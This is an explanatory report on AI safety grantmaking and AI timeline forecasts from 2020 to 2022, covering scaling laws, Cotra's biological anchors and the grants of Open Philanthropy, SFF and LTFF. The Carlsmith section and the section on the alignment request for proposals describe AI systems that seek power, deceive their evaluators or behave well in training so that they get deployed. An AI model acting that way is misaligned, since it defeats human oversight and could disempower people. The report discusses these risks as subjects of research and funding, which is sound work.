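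Open Philanthropy often could not tell whether a project in AI governance, which covers the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI, would help or do harm. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published in December 2020, calls this "sign uncertainty" and uses a calculation to show why it matters. It gives the example of stricter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the risk of a catastrophe or might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

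Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. A second grant of the same size has the same chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected benefit is 40 − 20 = 20 units, so each unit costs $50,000. A funder that accepts many failures in the hope of a few great successes can still reject the second grant, because its failures may do harm as well as waste money.

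Open Philanthropy favoured research into which goals were worth pursuing, training and scholarships, and advice to governments. It had no fixed list of policy goals it thought worth supporting, and it had not decided on its funding bar (the lowest expected benefit per dollar it would accept) for work on the long-term future.

Open Philanthropy also said that its governance spending varied so much because it depended on how much time staff could give to the area, and especially on which opportunities they happened to find that year. Its grants fit this account. It made 17 grants in 2020 at least partly for governance, compared with two in 2019, but the 2020 grants almost certainly totaled less because one of the 2019 grants went to CSET. Some of the new grants only paid people to look for projects. Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI Accident Risk and Technology*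 records a $67,000 planning grant to a Stanford center. A consultancy received $25,000 for similar work, according to Longterm Wiki's *Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel LLC — AI Accident Risk and Technology*.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had more good applications than money. In its *May 2021* payout report, the fund's managers expected to be able to spend $3 million to $8 million in 2021, at least twice as much as in 2020. They described a funding gap and had asked SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million to help fill it. Open Philanthropy's reserves could have covered that gap many times over, so LTFF's shortage does not mean that money was scarce across the field.

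### Grants that GPT-3 could have influenced

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 at the end of May 2020. By then Open Philanthropy had already made the CSET grant, both grants to MIRI and both years' fellowship awards. Grants took time to investigate, so GPT-3 probably had little effect on grants made that summer either.

That date is an imperfect dividing line because Karnofsky, who was on OpenAI's board, may have known about GPT-3 early. Open Philanthropy's *Research & Updates* page lists a January 2020 conversation with Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-wrote OpenAI's paper on how language models improve with scale. Around March, Open Philanthropy gave Johns Hopkins University $55,000 to support Kaplan and a colleague. This shows an early interest in the people studying scale, though the grant was tiny.

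The grant most likely to have been influenced by GPT-3 is the one Open Philanthropy made in November 2020 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Neil Thompson studies trends in computing and their effects on AI. But Open Philanthropy was already working on its timelines reports before GPT-3 appeared, including one on how much computing power would match a human brain, so it had reason to fund Thompson's research anyway. The November grants to the Future of Life Institute and AI Impacts totalled only $226,000, and Open Philanthropy had funded both organisations before.

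Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant in January 2021, giving CSET $8 million on top of its original funding. The decision may date from late 2020, since Karnofsky listed continued support for CSET among that year's highlights in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*. GPT-3 could have affected the timing or the amount, but Open Philanthropy had chosen CSET two years earlier for other reasons.

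Tallinn's increase in the second half of 2020 fits the timing better. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was planning a larger round before applications closed on 5 September. *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020) estimated a total of $2.5 million to $3 million, compared with a planned $0.8 million to $1.5 million for the first half. The second round ended up about a fifth above the top of its range, as the first had. The larger plan could reflect GPT-3, but also Tallinn's cryptocurrency wealth or SFF's growing experience.

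LTFF received three times as many applications in its November 2020 round as in the round before, and twice as many good ones. Its managers guessed that this was mostly due to better outreach, especially through 80,000 Hours' job board and newsletter.

Open Philanthropy's overall plans changed little. In his review of 2020, Karnofsky did not mention GPT-3, and he kept the giving target for 2021 at over $200 million across all causes, the same as for 2020. He said Open Philanthropy wanted to work out how quickly to increase its giving, but the spending model it had built for this covered only causes such as global health. AI could still have received a larger share of an unchanged total.

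## Scaling results and compute-based forecasts, 2020 to 2022

In 2020, the evidence about the pace of AI progress changed much more than Open Philanthropy's plans did. In January, OpenAI researchers found that language models improve predictably as they grow. In September, Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of transformative AI that relied partly on OpenAI's results.

### The scaling laws

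A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts, and is higher when the model gives less probability to the tokens that actually come next.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The shape of the network made little difference. Loss depended mainly on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute, and it followed a power law in each. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, the loss L was:

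L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Under a power law, multiplying the number of parameters, N, by a given factor always changes the loss by the same proportion. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which lowers it by 5% whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. The exponent is 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Ten times as much compute therefore lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

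These returns are small, but a company could estimate them before paying for a larger model. Kaplan and colleagues also found that as a compute budget grows, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of data only as compute to the power 0.27. A company with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3.

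Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the trend was weakening at the largest scales they tested, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

### What GPT-3 added

GPT-3, released in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest model in the January study. The formula above gives a loss of 2.30 for 1.5 billion parameters and 1.60 for 175 billion. That drop raises the typical probability a model assigns to the correct next token from 10% to 20%. These numbers do not apply exactly to GPT-3, because OpenAI trained it on different text and stopped while its loss was still falling, but OpenAI reported that the loss stayed close to the power law at the new scale.

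GPT-3 could also translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training. The scaling laws had not predicted this, since they describe only the average loss.

For the same reason, GPT-3 did not show how much more compute a model would need to do scientific research, or whether more compute would be enough. It also did not show that a model could master a difficult new skill from a few examples. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) points out that a model given two examples of English sentences translated into French already knows both languages and only has to recognise what the user wants.

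### The biological anchors report

Cotra did most of the work on *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) between May 2019 and July 2020, starting a year before GPT-3 came out. In the report, she asked readers not to share the conclusions widely, partly because they did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP, she defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now, or 20% to 30% a year.

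The report estimates how much compute it would take to train a single model with that effect using 2020 algorithms, and then when a developer could afford that much. Cotra chose compute because it is easy to measure and because many older AI methods began to work only when researchers had more of it.

No one had trained such a model, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. She considered six ways to do this, which she called biological anchors. The table gives the median requirements from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* and the weights from Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, both summaries of the report.

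| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized model with a horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized model with a horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
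| Long horizon | A brain-sized model with a horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to find out whether a change has made a model better or worse at a task. A slot machine player gets this feedback in a second, while a company founder may wait ten years. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the report. Epoch AI's summary gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%. The table reverses these two figures, but the three horizons total 65% in both summaries. Cotra assigned the last 10% to the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

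The lifetime and evolution anchors show how widely the estimates vary. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs 10^24 over the roughly 10^9 seconds of childhood and adolescence, only about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Cotra raised the requirement to 10^28 because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones and because a much lower figure would imply that existing systems should already be transformative. For evolution, she treated the average animal as a nematode worm and multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals and 10^5 operations a second, which gives 10^41 operations.

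### A worked example

The medium horizon has the largest weight, so it is a useful example of how to get from a compute requirement to a date. Cotra started with 10^15 operations a second for the brain and multiplied by ten because she assumed an artificial system would be less efficient. Drawing partly on results from Kaplan and colleagues, she also assumed that the training data needed grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. For a brain-sized model, this gives about 10^30 FLOP for each second of horizon. The middle of the medium range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 32,000 seconds, or nine hours, so training would take about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, 100 billion times as much as GPT-3.

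Three trends then bring this requirement within reach:

- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two years, up to a total improvement of 1,000 times.
- A dollar buys 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and the amount doubles every 2.5 years, up to a total improvement of a million times.
- The largest training budget is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

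An earlier study had found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra expected algorithms to progress more slowly towards transformative AI, because researchers could not test their methods directly on a system that did not exist. She expected hardware to improve faster than its recent trend of doubling every three to four years.

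The table follows these trends, starting from a GDP of $21 trillion in 2020 that grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Compute needed in FLOP | FLOP per dollar | Cost of training | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^17 | $13 quadrillion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | 9 × 10^32 | 1.6 × 10^18 | $590 trillion | $5.7 billion |
| 2040 | 3 × 10^31 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $1.2 trillion | $180 billion |
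| 2043 | 3 × 10^31 | 5.9 × 10^19 | $510 billion | $410 billion |
| 2044 | 3 × 10^31 | 7.8 × 10^19 | $390 billion | $430 billion |

On these assumptions, a developer could first afford the training in 2044. That is probably a few years earlier than Cotra's model gives for this anchor, because algorithms in the table improve at full speed until they reach their limit in about 2040, while in her report they slow down and reach it only around 2100. If algorithms had improved only 100-fold by the time of training, the date would be 2051.

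The same method applied to the other medians, with Cotra's separate assumptions about algorithms for each, gives about 2028 for the lifetime anchor, 2038 for the short horizon, 2041 for the genome and 2055 for the long horizon. The evolution anchor gives a date well after 2100.

Cotra gave each of her six anchors a wide range of possible compute requirements, combined the ranges by weight, and calculated the chance that training would be affordable by each year. Epoch AI reports the result as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. The probability stays below 80% this century mainly because she gave 10% weight to the evolution anchor and another 10% to the possibility that the requirements exceed all the anchors.

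### Carlsmith and Davidson

Cotra took her estimate of the brain's computing power from another Open Philanthropy report, Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). It estimated that a computer would probably need between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second to do what the brain does. One argument for a figure in that range is based on the brain's roughly 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each receives about one signal a second, and handling a signal takes about one operation, the total is about 10^15 operations a second.

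A brain estimate 100 times higher means a model 100 times larger, which needs about 40 times as much data, so training takes about 4,000 times as much compute. In the worked example, the low end of Carlsmith's range moves the date from 2044 to 2033, and the high end moves it to about 2079.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published two reports in 2021 that did not rely on comparisons with the brain. In the March report, on "semi-informative priors", he estimated the chance of human-level AI from how long researchers had been trying to build it, ignoring how close they seemed. He treated the decades since 1956 as a series of unsuccessful attempts. A long run of failures lowers the chance of success in the next year but does not reduce it to zero. His central estimate was an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036.

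Davidson's June report examined whether AI could cause "explosive growth", defined as growth in the world economy of at least 30% a year. He found no good reason in economic theory or history to rule this out during the century, and concluded that it was plausible if AI could replace human workers in most tasks. The report mattered to Cotra's forecast because she defined transformative AI by its effect on growth.

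Both forecasts can be compared with Karnofsky's 2016 claim that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Cotra's estimate for 2036 was about 15%, and Davidson's was 8%. Neither gave Open Philanthropy much reason to think its original estimate had been badly wrong.

### Objections to biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that forecasters can learn almost nothing from the brain's computing power about how much a machine will need, because engineers and evolution reach their results in different ways. He added that researchers could discover much more efficient methods than those of 2020, and that no one could predict how much compute those methods would save. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the problem with a Victorian scientist who notices that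 the moon travels through space and concludes that people will build spaceships once they can build ships as big as the moon.

In the LessWrong replies to the December 2025 discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky restated his position that neither he nor Cotra knew the date, but that her premises were "clearly false". He wrote that if he had to name the direction of her error, her timelines were too long.

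Karnofsky defended a more modest use of the report, arguing that biological anchors bound the date of transformative AI but do not pinpoint it. He considered training one enormous model by trial and error a crude and expensive method. But if it would probably work and probably be affordable this century, he argued, transformative AI is likely this century even if researchers find a better way. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he added that most of the criticism addressed assumptions the report explicitly did not make.

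This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. A more efficient method would bring the date forward, so discovering one would not undermine a claim that the date is unlikely to be later than some year. But the bound fails if compute is not enough. Karnofsky acknowledged in *Forecasting transformative AI* that developers would also need researchers, experiments and a way to let a model attempt tasks such as scientific work an enormous number of times, which might prove too difficult. He thought the report was more likely to put the date too late than too early.

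The distinction between a bound and a best guess is also less clear in practice. Karnofsky wrote that his best guesses were similar to the report's, which he gave as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. A funder can use the bound to justify prioritizing AI, but needs a more precise estimate of timing to decide how quickly to spend.

The report's median is sensitive to choices that have little evidence behind them. Astral Codex Ten gave the lifetime anchor more weight than Cotra did and the genome anchor less, and assumed slower economic growth and smaller AI budgets. These and a few other changes moved the median from 2052 to about 2065. One participant in the 2025 discussion remembered adjusting every parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Another replied that a method that could produce either date might only reflect the user's intuition.

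Cotra had spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on hardware prices, algorithms and budgets, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Her combined range for the requirement still covered more than 20 orders of magnitude. David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, had reviewed a draft in April 2020. He mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, which combined anchors based on very different ideas of what training requires, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*.

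One of her less studied inputs, a 2020 projection of a $1 billion training run by 2025, was more accurate than some outsiders' forecasts. Participants in the LessWrong discussion contrasted it with a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with strong records expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave about 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her odds for 2036 tripled from 0.18 to 0.54, which is equivalent to seeing evidence three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by then as if it does not.

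Her most important reason, which had little to do with new results, was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because AI systems would then speed up the development of better ones, which could automate the other sciences. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. Programming also seemed easier to learn with a short horizon, because developers had plenty of code to train on and a model might not need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently before it could accelerate AI research.

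She therefore gave more weight to short horizons, including the possibility that a larger version of GPT-3 would need little additional training. She also expected profits from early AI products to pay for faster progress in hardware and algorithms than she had originally assumed.

Some of her reasons came from developments since 2020. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, as she had expected, and progress on some tests had been faster than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. Correcting that error alone moves the worked example from 2044 to about 2040.

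In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the best amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, faster than Kaplan and colleagues had estimated. This implied a later date in Cotra's forecast, because she had set the size of her model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now needed more data and more compute. One reader objected that a better way of using compute should bring AI closer. That is true for reaching a given loss, which a smaller model trained on more data could now do, but Cotra's method held the model's size fixed.

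In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The definitions differ from Cotra's, but if these forecasts are right, both her medians were more than a decade too late.

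### Did the forecasts affect grants?

The most direct link between these forecasts and funding is in a draft of Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021), which offered up to $750,000 for projects lasting up to two years, with applications due in December 2021. In its section on the risks, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote that they thought it plausible that, later in the century, AI would do most productive work more cheaply than people. A footnote cited Cotra's report, both of Davidson's reports, and Karnofsky's essays on the "most important century". Open Philanthropy's largest AI award of 2022 was for alignment projects of this kind.

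The footnote shows that the forecasts were part of the argument for a grant programme, but not that they determined its size or timing. The claim about "later this century" would hold with a median of either 2040 or 2070. Beckstead and Bergal also warned that their views might not represent Open Philanthropy's.

In Open Philanthropy's annual review for 2021, *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger planned to roughly double total giving across all causes in 2022, but did not cite any AI forecast as a reason. They listed Davidson's growth report under research, separately from grants.

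In her 2022 update, Cotra wrote that an earlier date should in theory lead Open Philanthropy to give AI a larger share of its money relative to causes such as biosecurity. She said it made no difference in practice, because Open Philanthropy had already wanted to spend more on AI and was limited by the staff time needed to find and assess grants. This is strong evidence against a simple link between her revised forecast and the budget, since she made the forecast and worked at Open Philanthropy. She did expect the new date to make her more forceful when recruiting people to work on AI safety.

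Later accounts disagree. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that views like Cotra's would determine MIRI's chances of funding. He recalled them saying the same of Carlsmith's 2021 report on whether AI might seek power over people, which put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He believed that long timelines and low risk estimates had governed Open Philanthropy's grants, and asked for evidence to the contrary.

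A reply on LessWrong stated that many staff expected AI sooner than Cotra's median, and that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks, where staff thought they could help more. Both accounts could be partly true if Cotra's median shaped what Open Philanthropy told MIRI while programme staff chose other grants with earlier dates in mind. Both rest on memory, and neither names a grant whose amount changed because of a forecast.

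Publication dates are also a poor guide to when staff changed their minds. Open Philanthropy's larger research projects usually took more than a year, including a long period of outside review. One participant recalled that by December 2021, more than a year before publication, Davidson had a working model of how quickly AI might improve.

Well before GPT-3, some people close to Open Philanthropy expected AI much sooner than Cotra later did. In a 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded, eight people gave median dates for human-level AI between 2024 and 2079, with a middle answer of 2034. A funder who trusted those researchers could have taken an early date seriously without the scaling laws, and might have moved its estimate later after reading Cotra's report.

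No available grant record or annual review from 2020 to 2022 gives a change in a forecast as the reason for increasing an AI safety grant or budget.

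## 2021: funders' essays, rising fortunes and larger grants

Open Philanthropy awarded at least $69 million for AI safety in 2021, almost as much as the $72.3 million it awarded in 2022. During 2021, two of its staff published long arguments for taking the risks of AI seriously, and rising prices for technology shares and cryptocurrency made the field's main donors much richer. Some of the large grants came before the arguments were published, which helps to separate the influence of the arguments from that of the donors' new wealth.

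### The "most important century"

In July 2021, Karnofsky began a series of essays on a new blog, Cold Takes, about why this century could be the most important in human history. His summary, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, has five steps:

1. Advanced technology could eventually produce a stable civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. It might be wonderful or terrible.
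2. AI that automates scientific research could bring that future much closer.
3. AI of this kind will probably arrive before 2100.
4. These claims sound too wild to believe, but the present is already a very unusual time.
5. People alive now may therefore be able to affect an enormous number of future lives, and they are not ready to do so.

The second step relies on a feedback loop in economic growth. For most of history, more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. In Karnofsky's illustration, eight people start with eight units of food and each has an idea that raises output by half. Output grows to 8 × 1.5^8 = 205 units, enough to feed 205 people, who then have 205 ideas. The loop broke about two hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra output began to make people richer instead of increasing their number. AI systems that can do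 research could restore the loop, because a richer economy could run more of them.

For the fourth step, Karnofsky argued that today's growth must eventually slow down, though it might speed up or collapse first. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 10^86 times as large after 10,000 years, but the galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms.

In his *"Most important century"* series on Cold Takes, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He based these figures mainly on the biological anchors report, though his were slightly more cautious than the report's. He acknowledged that no expert consensus supported his claims, but said none contradicted them either, because no established field studied the question.

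Karnofsky also named two weak points. The first was how complete automation would have to be. If AI did 90% of the work on a research project and people did the other 10% at their old speed, the project could go at most ten times as fast, far short of unlimited growth. The second was "lock-in", the idea that choices made during the transition would fix the long-run future. This century would matter much less if later generations could easily reverse those choices.

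A reader could accept every step of Karnofsky's argument and still not know how much to spend. He warned that many actions could help or harm, and that it was hard to tell which. He ended with a "call to vigilance", advising readers to take robustly good actions and prepare for later opportunities rather than rush to act.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the risk

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), first shared as a draft in April 2021, addresses a narrower question. It considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. They also make plans to achieve objectives and understand the world well enough to see how power would help. The danger is that flawed objectives might lead them to seek power in ways nobody intended.

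His argument has six premises. He estimates the probability of each given that all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the estimates gives the probability that all six will be true by 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Developers have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power are much harder to build than systems that seek it but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
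| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result changes in proportion to each number, so raising the probability of the third premise from 40% to 80% would double the result to about 10%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

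Long chains of premises can also mislead people who are merely cautious at every step, since six premises at 80% each give only 26%. The method works only if the estimator judges each premise as if the earlier ones were true. For example, in a world where AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, a further loss of control is more likely than it looks from today. Leaving out a necessary step, however, makes the result too high. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument and adds the precondition that some AI systems know whether they are in training or in use.

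### Reasons for spending or explanations of it

Neither author proposed a budget. Carlsmith chose not to address what could reduce the risk or how such work compared with other causes. A funder would need to know both to decide whether a 5% risk justified a grant, since spending on even a large risk is a poor use of money if it cannot reduce that risk. He described his report as an analysis of a core argument that had already motivated much of the concern about AI.

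Karnofsky wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few years", through discussions and research by Open Philanthropy's staff. He published the essays to draw attention to the argument or invite criticism that might change his mind. Open Philanthropy had listed AI as a focus area since 2016, so the essays mostly explained an existing priority.

Karnofsky and Berger wrote that the team behind the essays' research was assessing the risks of transformative AI and "what that means for today's priorities". Strong evidence against the risk could presumably have led Open Philanthropy to cut its AI budget, so the research may have protected the existing budget even if it did not cause an increase.

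### The plan to double giving

In June 2021, Open Philanthropy promoted Alexander Berger to co-chief executive and divided its work into two portfolios. Berger ran global health and wellbeing. Karnofsky, who was publicly arguing that AI might decide humanity's future, took direct responsibility for longtermism, which covered work to make a very long-lasting and positive future more likely, including the AI grants.

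Open Philanthropy had planned to recommend over $200 million in grants across all causes in 2021, but recommended over $400 million. It aimed to roughly double that amount in 2022 and triple it by 2025, which would be about $800 million and $1.2 billion.

The plan set no target for AI, and AI awards rose by at most about 4% between 2021 and 2022 rather than doubling. Most of the growth in 2021 had come from giving to global health.

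Open Philanthropy also tried to recruit more people who could assess grants. It had hired 27 full-time staff since its previous review, and planned to hire more than 30 in 2022 and over 100 in the next four years. In 2021 it also started several programmes with open applications, which funded students and people early in their careers, academics developing courses, and organisers of university groups. The largest programme, a $150 million competition for grant programmes at other foundations, had no particular connection with AI.

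### The large grants

Four recipients account for most of the AI money that Open Philanthropy awarded or announced in 2021.

| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | January 2021 | $12.0 million | 5 years | Research and student training |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | August 2021 | $38.9 million | 3 years | General support, especially for work on security and AI |
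| Redwood Research | 2021 | $9.4 million | Not stated | General support for alignment research |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | March 2022 | $13.3 million | 4 years | Research on trends in AI and computing |

CHAI's grant renewed an earlier one. Open Philanthropy had given $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center in August 2016, and that money was due to run out in 2021, which explains the timing of the renewal. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* now lists the renewal at $11,955,246, after a change to the amount in April 2024. McAleese gives $11 million. By Good Ventures' figure, annual support rose from $1.1 million to $2.4 million. Karnofsky's essays and Carlsmith's draft can't explain the increase because the decision came before both, though Karnofsky and Carlsmith may already have held the same views privately.

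CSET's August grant came on top of $55 million in 2019 and $8 million in January 2021. According to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, Open Philanthropy intended it to supplement its original support, particularly for work on security and AI. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported a $42 million grant that would fund the center through 2025. That higher figure probably includes a separate $3.33 million biosecurity project at CSET, which Good Ventures lists in the same month. Excluding that project, Open Philanthropy's three grants total $101.9 million, or $14.6 million a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with $11 million a year in the original plan.

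Open Philanthropy's original support had depended heavily on Matheny, but by the time of the renewal Dewey Murdick had replaced him. Murdick told The Hoya that the first grant had been a risk and that the new one validated the center's work. He was assessing his own center, but the larger amount is consistent with his view. CSET's record over two and a half years is a simpler explanation for the renewal than a new forecast about AI.

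Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to Redwood Research for general support, totalling $9,420,000. Nick Beckstead investigated the grants. Redwood was new, so funding it added an organisation to the field.

The grant to MIT was the most closely connected with forecasting. In November 2020, Open Philanthropy had given Neil Thompson's group $550,688 to study how better algorithms affect economic growth, collect data on the computing power that machine learning methods use, and model the cost of deep learning projects. Better data on these subjects would have improved a forecast like Cotra's. The new grant was 24 times as large, and Thompson would use it to hire staff and expand his laboratory, according to Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)*.

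Karnofsky and Berger listed a major MIT grant among their 2021 recommendations, but the database dates the $13.3 million award to March 2022. If they meant the same grant, counting it in 2021 would raise that year's AI total to at least $83 million and cut the 2022 total to $59 million, a fall of more than a quarter.

### The call for deep learning projects

Open Philanthropy's call for alignment projects shows most clearly how the essays and reports influenced grantmaking. In the published version, Open Philanthropy set a deadline of 10 January 2022 and raised the limit for each project from the draft's $750,000 to $1 million over two years. It also cut the page limit for project descriptions from ten to five.

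The call was open to academics, companies and independent researchers, and covered four subjects:

- Measuring and forecasting risks, such as unexpected abilities in larger models
- Improving human feedback, so that people can train AI on tasks too complex for them to judge unaided
- Interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a neural network
- Truthful and honest AI, meaning systems that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe

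Beckstead and Bergal described the risks much as Carlsmith had. They worried that AI systems more capable than people might acquire undesirable objectives and keep power in unintended ways. For example, a system could learn to deceive the people evaluating it, or behave well during training so that its developers would release it. Open Philanthropy's draft call cited Carlsmith's report for these scenarios, along with the timeline reports and Karnofsky's essays.

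Applicants had to explain how a successful project would help prevent such failures or make humanity less likely to lose control, and Open Philanthropy promised to examine these explanations critically. The argument about power-seeking therefore affected which projects it chose. There is much less reason to think the argument affected how much it gave overall, because the call limited each project's budget but stated no total.

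In April 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded $14,459,002 to the 24 recipients named in its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, an average of about $600,000 each. Seven worked on human feedback, seven on truthful AI, six on interpretability and two on measuring risks; the other two are listed separately. Twenty were at universities or research institutes, including Stanford, Princeton, Cornell and Berkeley.

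The recipients included established machine learning professors, a group that Open Philanthropy had mostly reached through individual grants and fellowships. Some of the new grantees later received further funding, including David Bau of Northeastern University, who received another $562,128 over two years for research on interpreting language models. The call helped Open Philanthropy spend more partly because it brought in projects that its staff did not have to find themselves.

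### Tallinn's two grant rounds

SFF recommended $9.8 million across all causes in the first half of 2021 and $9.6 million in the second. Jaan Tallinn supplied $18.4 million of this, about five times what he had given through SFF's rounds in 2020.

The largest AI research grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) were $1,000,000 for David Krueger's group at Cambridge and $898,000 for work at CHAI by Andrew Critch, the fund's founder. For the second round, the fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $591,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI and $542,000 for Ought. Much of the other money went to community organisations and work on other risks, including $979,000 in the second round for a group that plans how to feed people after a global disaster.

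The same few people often helped decide these grants and ran organisations that received them. Oliver Habryka was a recommender in both rounds, ran LessWrong and helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). LessWrong and its parent organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, received $1.9 million over the year, including $500,000 from a new funder, the Casey and Family Foundation. LTFF received $2.1 million. These overlaps show how few people the field had to judge its projects, though they do not mean the grants were poor choices.

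The Long-Term Future Fund planned to spend $3 million to $8 million in 2021, and it received more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's two rounds than it had requested. Its May report listed 27 grants totaling $1.65 million. In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues listed another 18 grants worth $982,469 and announced that the fund would accept applications at any time instead of in rounds.

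Krueger's group received money from both LTFF and SFF. CHAI was then the only university group with a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety, so LTFF gave Krueger's group $200,000 to help pay for students and computers. LTFF arranged with SFF to get back the first $120,000 of any SFF grant to Krueger. SFF then recommended a $1 million grant, so LTFF's final cost should have been $80,000.

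LTFF's Adam Gleave also described how much he would pay for researchers to work more. He estimated that an extra $20,000 a year could free a doctoral student to do 2 to 8 more productive hours of work a week, or roughly $50 to $200 per extra hour. For a typical junior safety researcher, he would be very keen to pay $50 an hour, slightly in favour of paying $100 and inclined to refuse at $200. He said the limit could be four times higher or lower for a particular person. A larger budget would not help much if the fund could not find enough researchers worth paying at those rates.

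### Gifts of cryptocurrency

MIRI received its two largest gifts from individuals in May 2021. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), an anonymous investor gave 3,001 MKR tokens, connected with the lending project MakerDAO, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. Vitalik Buterin gave 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159.

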